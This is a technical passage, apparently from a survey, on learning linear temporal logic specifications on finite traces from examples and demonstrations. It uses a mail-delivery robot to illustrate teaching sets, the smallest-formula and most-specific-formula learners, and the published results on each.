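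The learner could instead judge the whole specification at once. G ¬h ∧ F(m ∧ F d) then passes because the delivery is a relevant event. But F(m ∧ F d) ∧ G(h → F d) passes for the same reason, even though the rule G(h → F d) is useless.

Another option is to replace every vacuous rule about the hazard zone with G ¬h, the harder formula from the vacuity test. This is cautious, and probably the right choice when the robot can always stay out of the zone. But it fails if a spill spreads to where the robot is standing. The robot has then violated G ¬h whatever it does next, so the formula gives it no reason to leave. To learn what the robot should do in that case, the learner would need to ask the owner or see a demonstration that starts inside the zone.

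## When a finite set of labelled examples singles out a formula

A learner that sees no failures cannot rule out a formula that is too general. Even if a person could label any trace as acceptable or unacceptable without error, no finite set of labelled traces would single out any formula in full LTLf. Restricting the language can help, but the restrictions that do tend to exclude formulas people would want to write.

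### Teaching sets

A set of labelled traces uniquely characterizes a formula within a hypothesis class if the formula fits all the labels and every other formula in the class that fits them is equivalent to it. Learning theorists also call such a set a teaching set. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, require the examples to identify the target for every learner whose hypothesis fits them. Otherwise, the teacher and learner could cheat by using the choice of examples as a code for the target.

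Take the earlier class of seven formulas for the mail robot, with G ¬h ∧ F(m ∧ F d) as the target. Three labelled traces characterize it:

- ({m}, {d}, {}, {}), labelled positive, refutes both formulas that require a two-step delay.
- ({m}, {h}, {d}, {}), labelled negative, refutes "true", F m and F(m ∧ F d).
- ({}, {}, {}, {}), labelled negative, refutes G ¬h.

Two traces would not be enough, because each of the three alternatives needs a different kind of trace to refute it. Only a positive example can refute the stricter version of the target that includes the delay. Refuting F(m ∧ F d) requires a negative trace that enters the hazard zone, and refuting G ¬h requires a negative trace that stays out of it.

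In a finite class every formula has a teaching set, because one example is enough to rule out each other formula. Goldman and Kearns show that a teacher sometimes needs that many examples. Suppose the class contains "true" and, for each of the 4096 possible four-step traces, a formula that forbids only that trace. To teach "true", the teacher must show all 4096 traces as positive examples. If "true" were not in the class, the teacher could teach any formula with one example, the trace it forbids, labelled negative.

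### One formula, three examples

In an infinite class, there may be no finite set of labelled examples that singles out a given formula. Ten Cate, Fisman and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* with the formula p ∧ X p, which requires p at the first two steps. They give one positive example, ({p}, {p}), and two negative ones, ({}, {p}) and ({p}, {}).

If the class allows only the propositions p and q, conjunction (∧) and *next* (X), the positive trace ({p}, {p}) and the negative traces ({}, {p}) and ({p}, {}) are a teaching set for p ∧ X p. Every formula in the class is a list of requirements such as "p at step 1" or "q at step 4". The positive trace has two steps and never contains q, so the formula can require only p at step 1, p at step 2, or both. The first negative trace rules out requiring p only at step 2, and the second rules out requiring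 it only at step 1, so the formula must require both.

If the class also includes disjunction (∨), no finite set of labelled examples singles out p ∧ X p. The formula (p ∧ X p) ∨ q fits the same three examples because q never occurs in them. A fourth example, ({q}) with a negative label, rules out this formula but not (p ∧ X p) ∨ X q. However many examples the teacher adds, a formula that places q at a step beyond the end of the longest one still fits them all.

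In full LTLf, no finite set of labelled examples singles out a formula, even up to equivalence. Let φ be any formula, and let n be the number of steps in the longest example. The formula Xⁿ true, with n copies of X, holds exactly on traces with more than n steps. So φ ∨ Xⁿ true and φ ∧ ¬Xⁿ true both agree with φ on every example. They disagree on every longer trace, so at least one of them is not equivalent to φ. For the mail robot, if the longest example has 1000 steps, the labels cannot exclude a rule that matches the intended one on runs of up to 1000 steps and permits anything in longer runs.

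### Which operators allow teaching sets

These rivals are contrived, and a natural response is to forbid the operators used to build them. Ten Cate and colleagues worked out exactly when this helps. They consider classes of formulas built from some selection of the operators U, F, X, ∧, ∨ and ¬ and the constants "true" and "false". They also treat XF ("at some later step") as a separate operator, so a class can have XF without F or X. If a class has at least two propositions and at least one temporal operator, every formula in it has a finite teaching set of finite traces exactly when the class is contained in one of the following six.

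| Operators allowed | Why finitely many traces are enough |
|---|---|
| XF, X, ∧, true | one long positive trace limits how deeply a formula can nest |
| F, ∨, true, false | the class has only finitely many non-equivalent formulas |
| F, ¬, true, false | the class has only finitely many non-equivalent formulas |
| F, XF, X, true | one long positive trace limits how deeply a formula can nest |
| X, ¬ | short traces reveal the operators one by one |
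| XF, ¬ | short traces reveal how many operators the formula nests |

The result in the first row comes from *Unique Characterisability and Learnability of Temporal Instance Queries* (Fortin, Konev and colleagues, 2022). The proof uses a trace of n + 1 steps in which every proposition is true at every step. A formula in this class holds on that trace exactly when it nests at most n temporal operators. Only finitely many non-equivalent formulas meet this condition, so the teacher can rule out the incorrect ones one at a time.

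Small additions to the class destroy the property. Fortin and colleagues had stated their result for a class that also contained "false", but ten Cate and colleagues found the proof flawed. With "false" in the class, no finite set of negative examples can separate "false" from Xⁿ m for every n, because Xⁿ m requires a pick-up at step n + 1 and so is false on any trace with fewer steps.

None of the six classes contains *until* (U), and none has both conjunction and disjunction. The rule G ¬h belongs to the third class because it is equivalent to ¬F h. The mail robot's full task belongs to none of them because it combines F with ∧.

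### Why "eventually" and "and" do not mix

Fortin and colleagues found that some formulas built only from F and ∧ cannot be singled out by any finite set of labelled examples. One is F(m ∧ d), which requires the robot to pick up and deliver mail in a single step. The competing formulas, F(m ∧ F d), F(m ∧ F(d ∧ F m)) and so on, require pickup and delivery to alternate.

Because F includes the present, a single step {m, d} satisfies every alternation, so every positive example of F(m ∧ d) also satisfies every rival alternation. In a negative example, pick-ups and deliveries never coincide, so an alternation of length k needs k different steps. An alternation longer than the longest negative example is therefore false on every negative example, and it fits all the labels.

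Replacing F with XF removes the problem, because each alternation then needs a new step and a positive trace such as ({}, {m, d}) has only one step after the first.

### "Eventually" and "within n steps"

The formula F m has an even simpler set of alternatives: "m within one step", "m within two steps", and so on. As explained earlier, every sufficiently long deadline fits any finite set of positive examples.

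Negative examples do not help distinguish F m from a deadline, because the only traces that violate F m are those without a pick-up, and they violate every deadline too. Labelled traces therefore cannot convey the absence of a deadline, although two are enough to convey any particular one. If the target is "within 50 steps", a positive trace with its first pick-up at step 50 and a negative trace with its first pick-up at step 51 eliminate F m and every other deadline.

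Prohibitions have the same problem with the labels reversed. Every positive example of G ¬h also satisfies alternative rules such as "no hazards in the first 50 steps". A negative example whose first hazard is at step 51 eliminates that rule but not "no hazards in the first 51 steps".

How much this matters depends on which rival formula the learner picks. Suppose a demonstration has a pick-up at step 1000. A learner that chose a deadline of 5000 steps would rarely behave differently from one that chose F m. But a learner that follows the subset principle would choose a deadline of 1000 steps and reject a pick-up at step 1001.

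### Limiting the size instead

A limit on formula size makes the class finite, so teaching sets exist again, and they can be small. For F(m ∧ d), Fortin and colleagues need two positive examples, ({m, d}) and ({}, {m, d}), and one negative example that alternates {m} and {d} often enough to satisfy any alternation that a formula within the limit can require. Their result covers only formulas without branching, so it excludes conjunctions such as F m ∧ F d.

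When formulas can branch, teaching sets can be exponentially large. Fortin and colleagues use four propositions and only the operators ∧ and XF to construct formulas whose length grows in proportion to n, but which take at least 2ⁿ⁺¹ positive examples to single out. For n = 20, that is more than two million traces.

A learner that chooses which traces to ask about still needs a teaching set, because it can guarantee its answer only when its labels exclude every other formula in the class. Typical formulas seem to need few labels, though. Roy and Huang tested a learner of this kind on 36 targets, with up to 5.1 million candidate formulas within the size limit. It identified all 36, and where it could ask about any trace, it needed an average of 6.2 labels beyond an initial ten. One target required a delivery after every pick-up and before the next. The learner found it with 20 labels, or 16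 when it could also ask the teacher for a hint in plain language. The 36 targets follow patterns common in practice, which may explain why they needed far fewer labels than the worst case.

### Traces that nobody can record

Every finite set of finite traces has a longest member, but one infinite trace can sometimes replace infinitely many finite ones. The trace {m}, {d}, {m}, {d}, repeated forever, violates F(m ∧ d) and satisfies every alternation, so as a negative example it rules out all those rivals. Ten Cate and colleagues prove that classes with X, ∧, ∨ and both constants have finite teaching sets if the examples can be infinite traces.

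A finite set of infinite traces still cannot separate F m from all its deadlines, because the first pick-up in any infinite trace that satisfies F m comes at some finite step. Ten Cate and colleagues therefore also consider transfinite traces, which continue after an infinite stretch. One such trace, with infinitely many empty steps followed by a pick-up, satisfies F m and violates every deadline.

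*Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)* (2026) proves that every formula built from F, XF, ∧, ∨ and the constants has a finite teaching set when transfinite traces are allowed as examples. The proof uses the fact that these formulas contain no negation, so making more propositions true in a trace, or inserting extra steps after its first step, cannot make a satisfied formula false. The resulting sets can be doubly exponential in the size of the formula.

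Even with these traces, any finite set of examples leaves infinitely many rivals to F(m ∧ d) if the class contains F, X, ∧ and ∨. For each n ≥ 1, one rival accepts every trace that satisfies F(m ∧ d), as well as every trace with a pick-up at each of the first n steps and a delivery at the next. A negative trace can refute at most one of these rivals. If it satisfied two, the delivery that ended the shorter series would coincide with a pick-up in the longer one, so the trace would satisfy F(m ∧ d) and could not be negative.

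### Patterns instead of traces

No robot can carry out a transfinite run, but a person can still describe its useful feature, which is that the wait can be as long as you like. Ten Cate and colleagues do this with schematic examples, which are patterns of conditions on successive steps. A star (∗) after a step or a fixed sequence of steps means that it can occur any number of times, including zero. A positive label means that every trace matching the pattern is acceptable, and a negative label means that none is.

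The pattern {}∗ {m}, any number of empty steps and then a pick-up, is a positive example of F m but not of any deadline. Four patterns are enough for the mail robot's whole task:

- (¬h)∗ (m ∧ ¬h) (¬h)∗ (d ∧ ¬h) (¬h)∗ is positive: a pick-up, then a later delivery, with no hazards.
- (¬h)∗ (m ∧ d ∧ ¬h) (¬h)∗ is positive: a pick-up and delivery in one step, with no hazards.
- true∗ h true∗ is negative: a hazard at any step.
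- (¬m ∧ ¬h)∗ (¬d ∧ ¬h)∗ is negative: no hazards, but also no delivery at or after a pick-up.

Every finite trace matches at least one of these patterns, so the patterns determine the label of every trace. They therefore single out the intended formula, G ¬h ∧ F(m ∧ F d), even among all LTLf formulas. No finite set of ordinary traces can do this.

Ten Cate and colleagues prove that finitely many patterns are enough to single out any formula built from XF, ∧, ∨ and the constants. They conjecture that some LTL formulas on finite traces cannot be singled out this way.

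Somebody who can write the four patterns above could probably have written the formula, so a more practical use of patterns might be to annotate demonstrations. If a person shows the robot the run ({m}, {}, {d}, {}) and adds that the wait at the second step could have any length, the demonstration becomes the pattern {m} {}∗ {d} {}. This one positive example rules out every formula that requires the accidental two-step delay or sets a time limit between pick-up and delivery.

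### Examples that suit one learner

A teaching set must lead every learner that fits the labels to the target, while a characteristic sample only has to do this for one particular learner. That learner outputs the target when given the sample, and still does so when any further correctly labelled examples are added. The characteristic sets of Lange and colleagues are similar, since they rely on a learner that follows the subset principle.

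Ten Cate and colleagues show that full LTL on finite traces has characteristic samples, although it lacks teaching sets. Their learner, like that of Yang and colleagues, returns the first formula on a fixed list that fits the examples. Only finitely many formulas come before the target, so a characteristic sample needs only one example to rule out each of them.

The characteristic sample depends heavily on the learner's list. If the list begins with "true" and then F m, a single negative trace without a pick-up is a characteristic sample for F m. Given the same trace, a learner whose list begins with the 100 shortest deadlines and then F m would answer "within one step". To reach F m, it would need a positive trace with its first pick-up at step 101. Both learners can reach F m, but teaching it with as few examples as possible requires knowing which formulas each learner tries first.

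## Choosing the smallest consistent formula

Learners most commonly order candidate formulas by size and return the smallest consistent one, which is a version of Occam's razor. If all the examples are successes, the smallest consistent formula is "true", so this policy needs some negative examples. With them, it usually finds a formula that classifies the examples correctly, but it finds the intended formula much less often.

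### How the search works

*Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (Neider and Gavran, 2018) turns the search into a series of problems for a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of constraints. Each problem is to find a formula with n distinct subformulas that fits the examples. The learner tries n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stops when it finds one.

The puzzle represents the unknown formula as a graph with one node per subformula. Some variables give each node's label, which is a proposition or an operator, and others give its inputs, which are earlier nodes. A third group gives the truth value of each subformula at each step of each example. Constraints tie these values to the meanings of the operators, so a node labelled ∧ is true at a step exactly when both its inputs are. The last node stands for the whole formula, so it must be true at the first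 step of every positive example and false at the first step of every negative one.

The following table shows a five-node solution, F(m ∧ F d), for one positive and one negative example. The digits are the truth values at steps 1 to 4.

| Node | Label | Inputs | Positive: ({m}, {}, {d}, {}) | Negative: ({}, {}, {d}, {m}) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d | none | 0010 | 0010 |
| 2 | F | 1 | 1110 | 1110 |
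| 3 | m | none | 1000 | 0001 |
| 4 | ∧ | 3 and 2 | 1000 | 0000 |
| 5 | F | 4 | 1000 | 0000 |

The search always ends if no trace is labeled both positive and negative, because a long enough formula can describe every difference between the two sets of examples. It can be slow, though, and Neider and Gavran's solver often timed out on samples of more than 2000 traces.

### Adding one negative trace

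Suppose a learner receives the two mail-robot demonstrations, ({m}, {}, {d}, {}) and ({}, {m}, {}, {d}), and one failure, ({m}, {}, {}, {}), in which the robot never delivers. Its formulas may use the operators ¬, ∧, ∨, →, X, F, G and U. No formula of size 1 is consistent with all three traces. At size 2, the failure satisfies F m, ¬d, ¬h and X true, which rules them out. Only F d remains, so the learner returns it.

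Suppose there is a second failure, ({}, {}, {d}, {m}), in which the robot delivers before picking anything up. This trace satisfies F d, which rules that formula out. The first failure differs from the first demonstration only in d, and the second differs from that demonstration only in m, so a formula that fits must mention both propositions. No formula of size 3 or 4 fits. At size 5, F(m ∧ F d) fits, and it expresses most of what the person wanted.

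G(m → F d) also has size 5 and fits, even though a robot that stands idle satisfies it. A different second failure would not have prevented a tie. That failure must contain a delivery to rule out F d, but no delivery at or after a pick-up, because that would also rule out F(m ∧ F d). If the failure contains a pick-up, it violates G(m → F d), so that formula fits. If it contains no pick-up, F m ∧ F d fits instead, again with size 5.

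The ban on the hazard zone is still missing, because h never occurs in these traces. Suppose the learner is also given the trace ({m}, {h}, {d}, {}), labeled a failure. The intended formula, G ¬h ∧ F(m ∧ F d), fits and has size 9, but F(m ∧ (¬h U d)) also fits and has size 7. The smaller formula keeps the robot out of the zone only between pick-up and delivery. The learner cannot return the intended formula until it is given a failure in which the robot enters the zone at some other time.

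### Reasons to prefer small formulas

Neider and Gavran argue that people find small formulas easier to read. In one test on a protocol by which computers elect a leader, they gave the learner 20 runs in which the computers disagreed about the leader and 20 in which they agreed. The smallest formula that separated the two groups described node 1 receiving no message from node 2 before committing to a leader, which pointed to the cause of the disagreement. A short formula suited the engineers because they wanted to know how the groups differed, whereas a person who demonstrates a task wants the formula to include all of the task's requirements.

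Small formulas also have less room to memorise the examples. Camacho and McIlraith (2019), in *Learning Interpretable Models Expressed in Linear Temporal Logic*, prefer them because simpler models tend to generalise better. In 1987 Anselm Blumer and colleagues made this kind of argument precise. Suppose the labelled traces are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and the learner chooses among K formulas. A formula that mislabels more than a fraction ε of traces fits N examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−εN). The probability that any such formula fits is therefore at most K e^(−εN). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every formula that fits has an error of at most

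(ln K + ln(1/δ)) / N

With 5.1 million candidates, 1000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 1.8%. A lower size limit leaves fewer candidates, which tightens the bound.

However, the bound depends on the number of candidate formulas, not their length. If a safety engineer wrote a list of 100 long formulas in advance and one of them fitted the sample, the guarantee would be even better. The bound also limits the error only on traces like those in the sample. If those are all successes, the formula "true" has no error because it accepts every trace.

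A formula can also have a very low error and still be wrong. Roy and Huang tested 135 incorrect formulas that a less thorough version of their learner had returned for tasks in simulated environments. Sixty random test runs exposed only 3 of them, and 300 runs exposed 21. Roy and Huang estimated that each of the others disagreed with the target on at most 0.2% of random runs.

### Size depends on the notation

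F(m ∧ F d) and G(m → F d) tie because the learner may use → as an operator. Without it, the second formula becomes G(¬m ∨ F d), which has size 6, so the learner chooses the first. If ¬m counts as a single node, as in Roy and Huang's count, the second formula has size 5 and the tie returns. Robots following the two formulas would behave very differently, so the choice between the formulas should not depend on how a programmer counts negations.

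Counting repeated subformulas only once can also reverse which of two formulas is smaller. *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compares F p ∨ F G p with F G p ∨ F G p. The first has five distinct subformulas and the second has four, because F G p counts once. If every occurrence counts, the first is smaller, with size 6 rather than 7.

*LTL-Based Non-Markovian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Afzal, Gambhir and colleagues, 2021) replaces the count with a score that the user can adjust. The score uses two factors between 0 and 1, β to penalise nesting and α to reduce the weight of later steps. If the first pick-up is at step t, F m scores βαᵗ, while G ¬h scores β times a sum of powers of α over the whole trace, which includes αᵗ. G ¬h therefore scores higher than F m on both mail-robot demonstrations, although F m is smaller. F m scores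 higher than F d, which is the same size, only because pick-ups come before deliveries. Afzal and colleagues acknowledge that such a score is subjective.

Neider and Gavran note that even with a fixed notation, several non-equivalent formulas can share the smallest size, and their learner does not rank them. It can produce more of them on request, which is sometimes useful. Zhang and colleagues had their tool list safety rules for a voting machine in order of size. Two of the rules have size 4. One allows a candidate to be selected only while a voter is in the booth. The other concerns when an election official may enter the booth, and captures a requirement that experts had left implicit in their analysis. A learner that stopped after finding one rule would have returned at most one of these two.

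### When the smallest formula is the right one

Neider and Gavran generated random traces and labelled them using common specification patterns, such as "p never happens after q". Their learner often recovered the exact pattern from a small subset of the traces. The patterns were short, and random traces break a rule in many different ways, unlike human demonstrations of a task.

Camacho and McIlraith recovered six simple formulas, such as p U q, from 5 to 11 examples each. Their learner proposed the smallest consistent formula, and an oracle with access to the target formula returned a counterexample to each wrong proposal. Under these conditions, the smallest consistent formula must eventually be correct.

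Larger target formulas require more examples. Roy and Huang's learner also starts from the smallest formula consistent with ten random labelled traces. It then needed an average of 0.6 further labels for targets of size 2 and 10.9 for targets of size 7. The learner was also given the target's size to within one.

Camacho and McIlraith got a different result without an oracle. They simulated an agent that assembles and ships five orders, and gave it four behaviours, each of which ships the orders in a different fixed sequence. The learner received a few runs of one behaviour as positive examples and a few runs of the others as negative examples. Most of the formulas it returned had size 3, and they classified new runs very accurately. One with a perfect score required order 5 to remain unshipped until four stacks were available, so an agent that followed it could ship the other four orders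 in any sequence, or not at all. Camacho and McIlraith point out that these simpler formulas separate the intended behaviour from the other three because of how the simulated world works, but do not describe it.

### Minimal formulas from unreliable recordings

Fahim and colleagues, who allow for sensor errors, compared minimal formulas with the rules that generated the examples. In one test, the rule was G((hot ∧ occupied) → X ac), meaning that whenever a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning is on at the next step. They introduced errors into the traces in four ways, and in three of them their learner returned G(ac → occupied), meaning that the air conditioning runs only when the room is occupied. This formula omits the temperature and the delay, and it reverses the implication, so a controller that never turned on the air conditioning would satisfy it.

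They also tested six common patterns. They judge that their method recovered part of the temporal structure in five of the six and came closer than two versions of an earlier tool. But none of the ten formulas it inferred across the two sets of tests is equivalent to the true one, and nine are smaller. For example, "x happens eventually" became "x happens at the first step".

Several settings made it easier for small formulas to fit. The learner could leave between 14% and 25% of the examples unexplained, depending on the test. For each remaining example, it had to fit only one of the traces that the sensors might have misread. The user could also influence the result by listing propositions that the formula had to mention. For the air conditioning, the list contained occupancy and the air conditioner but not heat, and heat appears in none of the four formulas. The authors call their results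 preliminary. They report no runs on error-free traces, so it is unclear how much of the mismatch comes from preferring small formulas and how much from the errors.

### Adding requirements

Neider and Gavran noted that users could also restrict the form of the formula, for example with a template. Zhang and colleagues let users state a wider range of requirements. In one of their examples, two processes in a program take turns using a shared resource. Every execution begins with process 0 at its first instruction. The formula a1₀ expresses only this fact, so it fits every correct run, and more runs would not rule it out.

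ATLAS accepts requirements on the form of the rule as well as examples. Its developers asked for a rule of the form G φ, with no temporal operators inside φ and as many mentions as possible of cs₀ and cs₁, which are true when the first and second process, respectively, are using the resource. ATLAS returned G ¬(cs₀ ∧ cs₁), which means that the two processes never use the resource at the same time. An engineer would want this rule, but the developers had already supplied much of it in their requirements.

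Zhang and colleagues then compared ATLAS with Neider and Gavran's tool on 138 problems, each with a list of acceptable answers. The older tool could not use the extra constraints, so it listed consistent formulas until it reached an acceptable one. It succeeded within three minutes on 35 problems, and ATLAS on 113. The researchers designed the problems to show what constraints can do. The older tool may also have failed on some problems because it was slow rather than because many smaller formulas came first.

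Constraints can also replace the preference for small formulas with a preference for small changes to an existing one. ATLAS was given a robot arm's old specification, "reach the green region and avoid the red one", and labelled runs for a new task. It kept as much of the old formula as it could and added "reach the blue region". The ban on the red region stayed because it was already in the old specification. This is probably more useful in practice than starting from nothing, since many new tasks are variations on old ones.

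### Adding an explanation in words

A demonstrator can also say what the task is. In *Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations*, Gupta, Komp and colleagues (2024) argue that a designer's explanation is a better guide than Occam's razor. Their tool, Janaka, gives the traces and the explanation to a language model, which proposes five formulas. If none fits well enough, the tool removes parts of the best ones and uses an optimiser to fill the gaps.

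The researchers judged the result good enough in 16 of 17 cases. With traces but no explanation, the language model produced hardly anything useful. Adding traces to the explanation improved its formulas in 10 cases and made no difference in 3. However, the researchers wrote each explanation from the formula they hoped to recover, so the explanations were probably more precise than an ordinary user's would be.

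They also graded the answers by hand, and a high grade did not guarantee a correct formula. In one case, opening a window (a) or door (b) was supposed to start a check for motion (c) that continued until the system found an intruder (d) and eventually raised an alarm (e). Janaka returned G((a ∨ b) → F(G c → (d ∧ F e))), which received 5 out of 5. If the system never checks for motion, G c is false and the inner implication holds vacuously, so a system that does nothing satisfies the formula.

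That experiment used ChatGPT-4, and language models have since become much better at translating instructions into temporal logic. But a good translation does not help if the explanation is wrong. Roy and Huang tested this with a simulated teacher who sometimes gave misleading hints. When the learner used a hint only to decide which formulas to compare first, it still identified the target in all 100 runs in which it could ask about any trace. When it used the hint to exclude formulas, it succeeded in 74 runs if the hint named the wrong kind of requirement, and in 58 if the hint stated a specific requirement the task did not have.

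## Choosing the most specific formula within a size limit

A learner that has only successful demonstrations can avoid the answer "true" by preferring specific formulas to small ones. A size limit stops it from memorising the demonstrations. This approach can recover a prohibition such as G ¬h, which a preference for small formulas cannot do. However, it also treats the demonstrator's habits as rules.

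### The problem

Avellaneda and Petrenko posed the problem for deterministic finite automata (DFAs), whose next state depends only on the current state and the next step of the trace, in *Inferring DFA without Negative Examples* (2019). Roy and colleagues extended it to LTLf. Given some demonstrations and a limit n, the learner must find a formula φ such that:

- every demonstration satisfies φ,
- φ has size at most n, and
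- no formula that meets the first two conditions is more specific than φ.

Such a formula is called language-minimal. The definition is the same for automata, with size measured by the number of states. The size limit makes the hypothesis class finite, so the earlier proof for finite classes applies. The learner therefore eventually succeeds if the demonstrations cover everything the intended formula allows.

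### How the answer changes with the limit

The last of the seven mail robot formulas, which adds the two-step delay to the task, can be shortened to G ¬h ∧ F m ∧ G(m → XX d), because the delay rule already guarantees a delivery after any pick-up. This form has size 12. The following table shows which of the seven formulas are language-minimal at each size limit, given the two original demonstrations.

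| Size limit | Language-minimal formulas | Four-step traces allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | 4096 |
| 2 | F m | 3840 |
| 3 or 4 | F m; G ¬h | 3840; 256 |
| 5 | F(m ∧ F d); G ¬h | 3328; 256 |
| 6 to 8 | F(m ∧ F d); G ¬h; G(m → XX d) | 3328; 256; 576 |
| 9 to 11 | G ¬h ∧ F(m ∧ F d); G(m → XX d) | 208; 576 |
| 12 or more | G ¬h ∧ F m ∧ G(m → XX d) | 20 |

The learner can return the intended formula, G ¬h ∧ F(m ∧ F d), only when the size limit is 9, 10 or 11. Even at those limits, it could equally well return the delay rule, which an idle robot satisfies.

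Ties like this occur because neither formula is more specific than the other. The idle robot violates the intended formula, and a robot that delivers promptly violates the delay rule. If all of LTLf is available and traces can be any length, five formulas already tie at a size limit of 2. Roy and colleagues' learner only has to return one language-minimal formula.

In full LTLf, even fewer size limits let the learner return the intended formula. At a limit of 10, the learner can also use G ¬h ∧ F(m ∧ XX d), which requires a delivery exactly two steps after some pick-up. This formula fits both demonstrations and is more specific than the intended one, so the learner cannot return the intended formula at any limit above 9. By a limit of 24, the learner can use a formula that accepts the two demonstrations and no other four-step trace.

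Avellaneda and Petrenko reasonably describe the size limit as setting the degree of approximation, but someone still has to choose it. A user who knew that the right limit was 9 would already know a good deal about the formula.

### Searching for a narrower automaton

Roy and colleagues' symbolic algorithm for automata starts from the one-state automaton that accepts every trace. It uses a SAT solver to search for an automaton that has at most n states, accepts every demonstration, and accepts a proper subset of the traces that the current automaton accepts. If the solver finds one, the algorithm replaces the current automaton with it and searches again. If none exists, the current automaton is language-minimal.

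The hard part is expressing "a proper subset" as constraints. Roy and colleagues do this by running the old and new automata side by side and recording which pairs of states they can reach on the same trace. The new automaton must be in a rejecting state whenever the old one is, so it accepts no additional traces. The solver must also find a trace that the old automaton accepts and the new one rejects. If such a trace exists, one exists with at most n² steps, so the solver can ignore longer ones.

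### Inventing negative examples

Comparing LTLf formulas is harder, because the automaton for a formula can be doubly exponential in the formula's size. Roy and colleagues' semi-symbolic algorithm therefore uses weaker constraints. The solver must find a formula that fits the demonstrations and excludes at least one trace that the current formula allows. This new formula may still allow traces that the current one forbids, so the algorithm checks for this separately.

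If the new formula is more specific than the current one, the program adopts it. Otherwise, it generates a trace that satisfies the new formula but violates the current one, labels that trace negative, and searches again. The negative label never rules out a formula more specific than the current one, because the trace violates every such formula too.

Their counterexample-guided algorithm, modelled on Avellaneda and Petrenko's method for automata, leaves the comparison out of the solver's constraints altogether. The solver receives only the demonstrations, the invented negatives and a list of discarded formulas. The program then handles each proposal in one of three ways:

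- If the proposal is equivalent to the current formula, the program discards it.
- If it is more specific, the program adopts it and invents a negative example that satisfies only the old formula.
- In any other case, the program rejects it and invents a negative example that satisfies only the proposal.

The printed pseudocode swaps the two formulas when it specifies the invented traces, but the accompanying explanation has them the right way round.

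Here is how such a search could begin for the mail robot, with a limit of 6 and "true" as the first guess.

| Proposal | Decision | Invented negative example |
|---|---|---|
| F m | adopt | ({}, {}, {}, {}) |
| F d | reject | ({}, {}, {d}, {}) |
| F(m ∧ F d) | adopt | ({m}, {}, {}, {}) |
| F(m ∧ XX d) | adopt | ({m}, {d}, {}, {}) |

In the last invented trace, the robot picks up the mail and delivers it one step later. The person would be happy with this, but the program labelled it a failure. It labelled the other three invented traces correctly, but only by luck, because its only information about the task is the two demonstrations. The labels result from a preference for narrow languages and carry no information about what the person wants.

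The labels also depend on the order of the proposals. Once the program has labelled the idle trace negative, it can no longer return G ¬h by itself, because an idle robot satisfies that formula. If the solver had proposed G ¬h first, the program would have adopted it and generated a trace with a hazard instead. So when several formulas are language-minimal, which one the program returns may depend on the solver's internals.

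Kasenberg and Scheutz, by contrast, compare the demonstrations with random runs of the environment. Those runs carry some information because they show what the agent could have done instead.

### Counting traces to break ties

Counting accepted traces can reduce the number of ties. In *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* (2026), Bordais and Neider look for the automaton with at most n states that accepts the fewest traces of up to 2n − 2 steps. If two automata of this size accept different languages, one accepts a trace within that length that the other rejects. An automaton with a strictly smaller language would therefore have a lower count, so the automaton with the lowest count must be language-minimal.

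Bordais and Neider prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether some suitable automaton has a count of at most k. A binary search over k can still find the smallest count. With eight states and three possible symbols at each step, there are 7,174,453 traces of up to 14 steps, so about 23 calls to a SAT solver are enough. The best known bound for the symbolic algorithm is exponential in n.

In practice, the symbolic algorithm needed at most about 20 rounds on the 28 samples that Roy and colleagues had used. It was also far faster than Bordais and Neider's own program, which minimises the count by integer programming instead of binary search. Counting was more useful for finding a good starting point. On three of the ten hardest samples, quickly searching for an automaton with a low count and then running the symbolic algorithm was much faster than running the symbolic algorithm alone.

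The same rule, applied to the four-step counts for the mail robot, would choose the intended formula at size limits of 9 to 11, because 208 is less than 576. At limits of 3 to 8, it would choose G ¬h, which an idle robot satisfies.

This bias towards prohibitions grows with the length of the traces. F m forbids about 0.1% of ten-step traces, whereas G ¬h forbids about 99.9%. Counting would therefore usually favour "never do this" over "do this at some point", regardless of which matters more to the person.

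### Tests on automata and common patterns

Roy and colleagues compared their symbolic algorithm with Avellaneda and Petrenko's on 28 random automata with 2 to 10 states. They generated 1000 accepted traces of 1 to 10 steps from each automaton. The symbolic algorithm needed on average 14% as many rounds but took 9% longer to run, presumably because each round gives the solver a larger problem. The comparison covered only speed and did not report how often either algorithm recovered the original automaton.

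Roy and colleagues also tested the method on 12 common LTLf patterns, such as "after b, a never happens". They generated 10,000 satisfying traces of ten steps from each pattern, and set a size limit of 10 and a time limit of 1000 seconds. The semi-symbolic algorithm was nearly three times as fast as the counterexample-guided one. It returned a formula at least as specific as the true one in 5 of the 12 cases, while the counterexample-guided algorithm did so in 3.

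These results are weak for a method meant to find specific formulas. A formula at least as specific as the true one may still be wrong, since it may forbid most of what the pattern allows. In the remaining cases, the learned formula allowed at least one trace that the true formula forbids. Some of those formulas may have been legitimate language-minimal answers, neither more nor less specific than the true formula, but Roy and colleagues do not report how many. Two of the patterns, with sizes of 17 and 19, were also too large to be found in the form given.

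Some of the failures may result from a limit on trace length. To guarantee a language-minimal formula, the semi-symbolic algorithm must consider separating traces of up to 2^(2ⁿ⁺¹) steps, a 617-digit number when n = 10. Roy and colleagues used a horizon of 8 steps instead, and acknowledge that the algorithm then no longer solves the stated problem. For example, ¬X⁸ h, which forbids a hazard at step 9, has size 10 and is more specific than "true". No trace of up to eight steps violates it, so the algorithm cannot distinguish the two formulas with this horizon. Roy and colleagues judge the resulting formulas good enough in practice.

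### What the drone formulas describe

Gaglione and colleagues also ran the learner on the 10,000 simulated drone flights mentioned earlier, which they divided into three clusters to describe the different strategies the drone had learned. The clusters were not separable, and the formulas described the whole dataset instead. The rule that the drone either always glides or never does has size 4 and took 36 seconds to find.

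Roy (2024), in *Learning Temporal Properties for Explainability and Verification*, lists three more of the learned formulas:

- G(yaw → roll): whenever the drone changes its yaw angle, it also changes its roll angle.
- G(low → G low): once the battery is low, it stays low.
- G((F target) → target): if the drone is at the target now or later, it is at the target now.

The first two probably reflect how drones turn and how batteries drain. They are useful for understanding the flights, but little help in working out what the drone was supposed to do.

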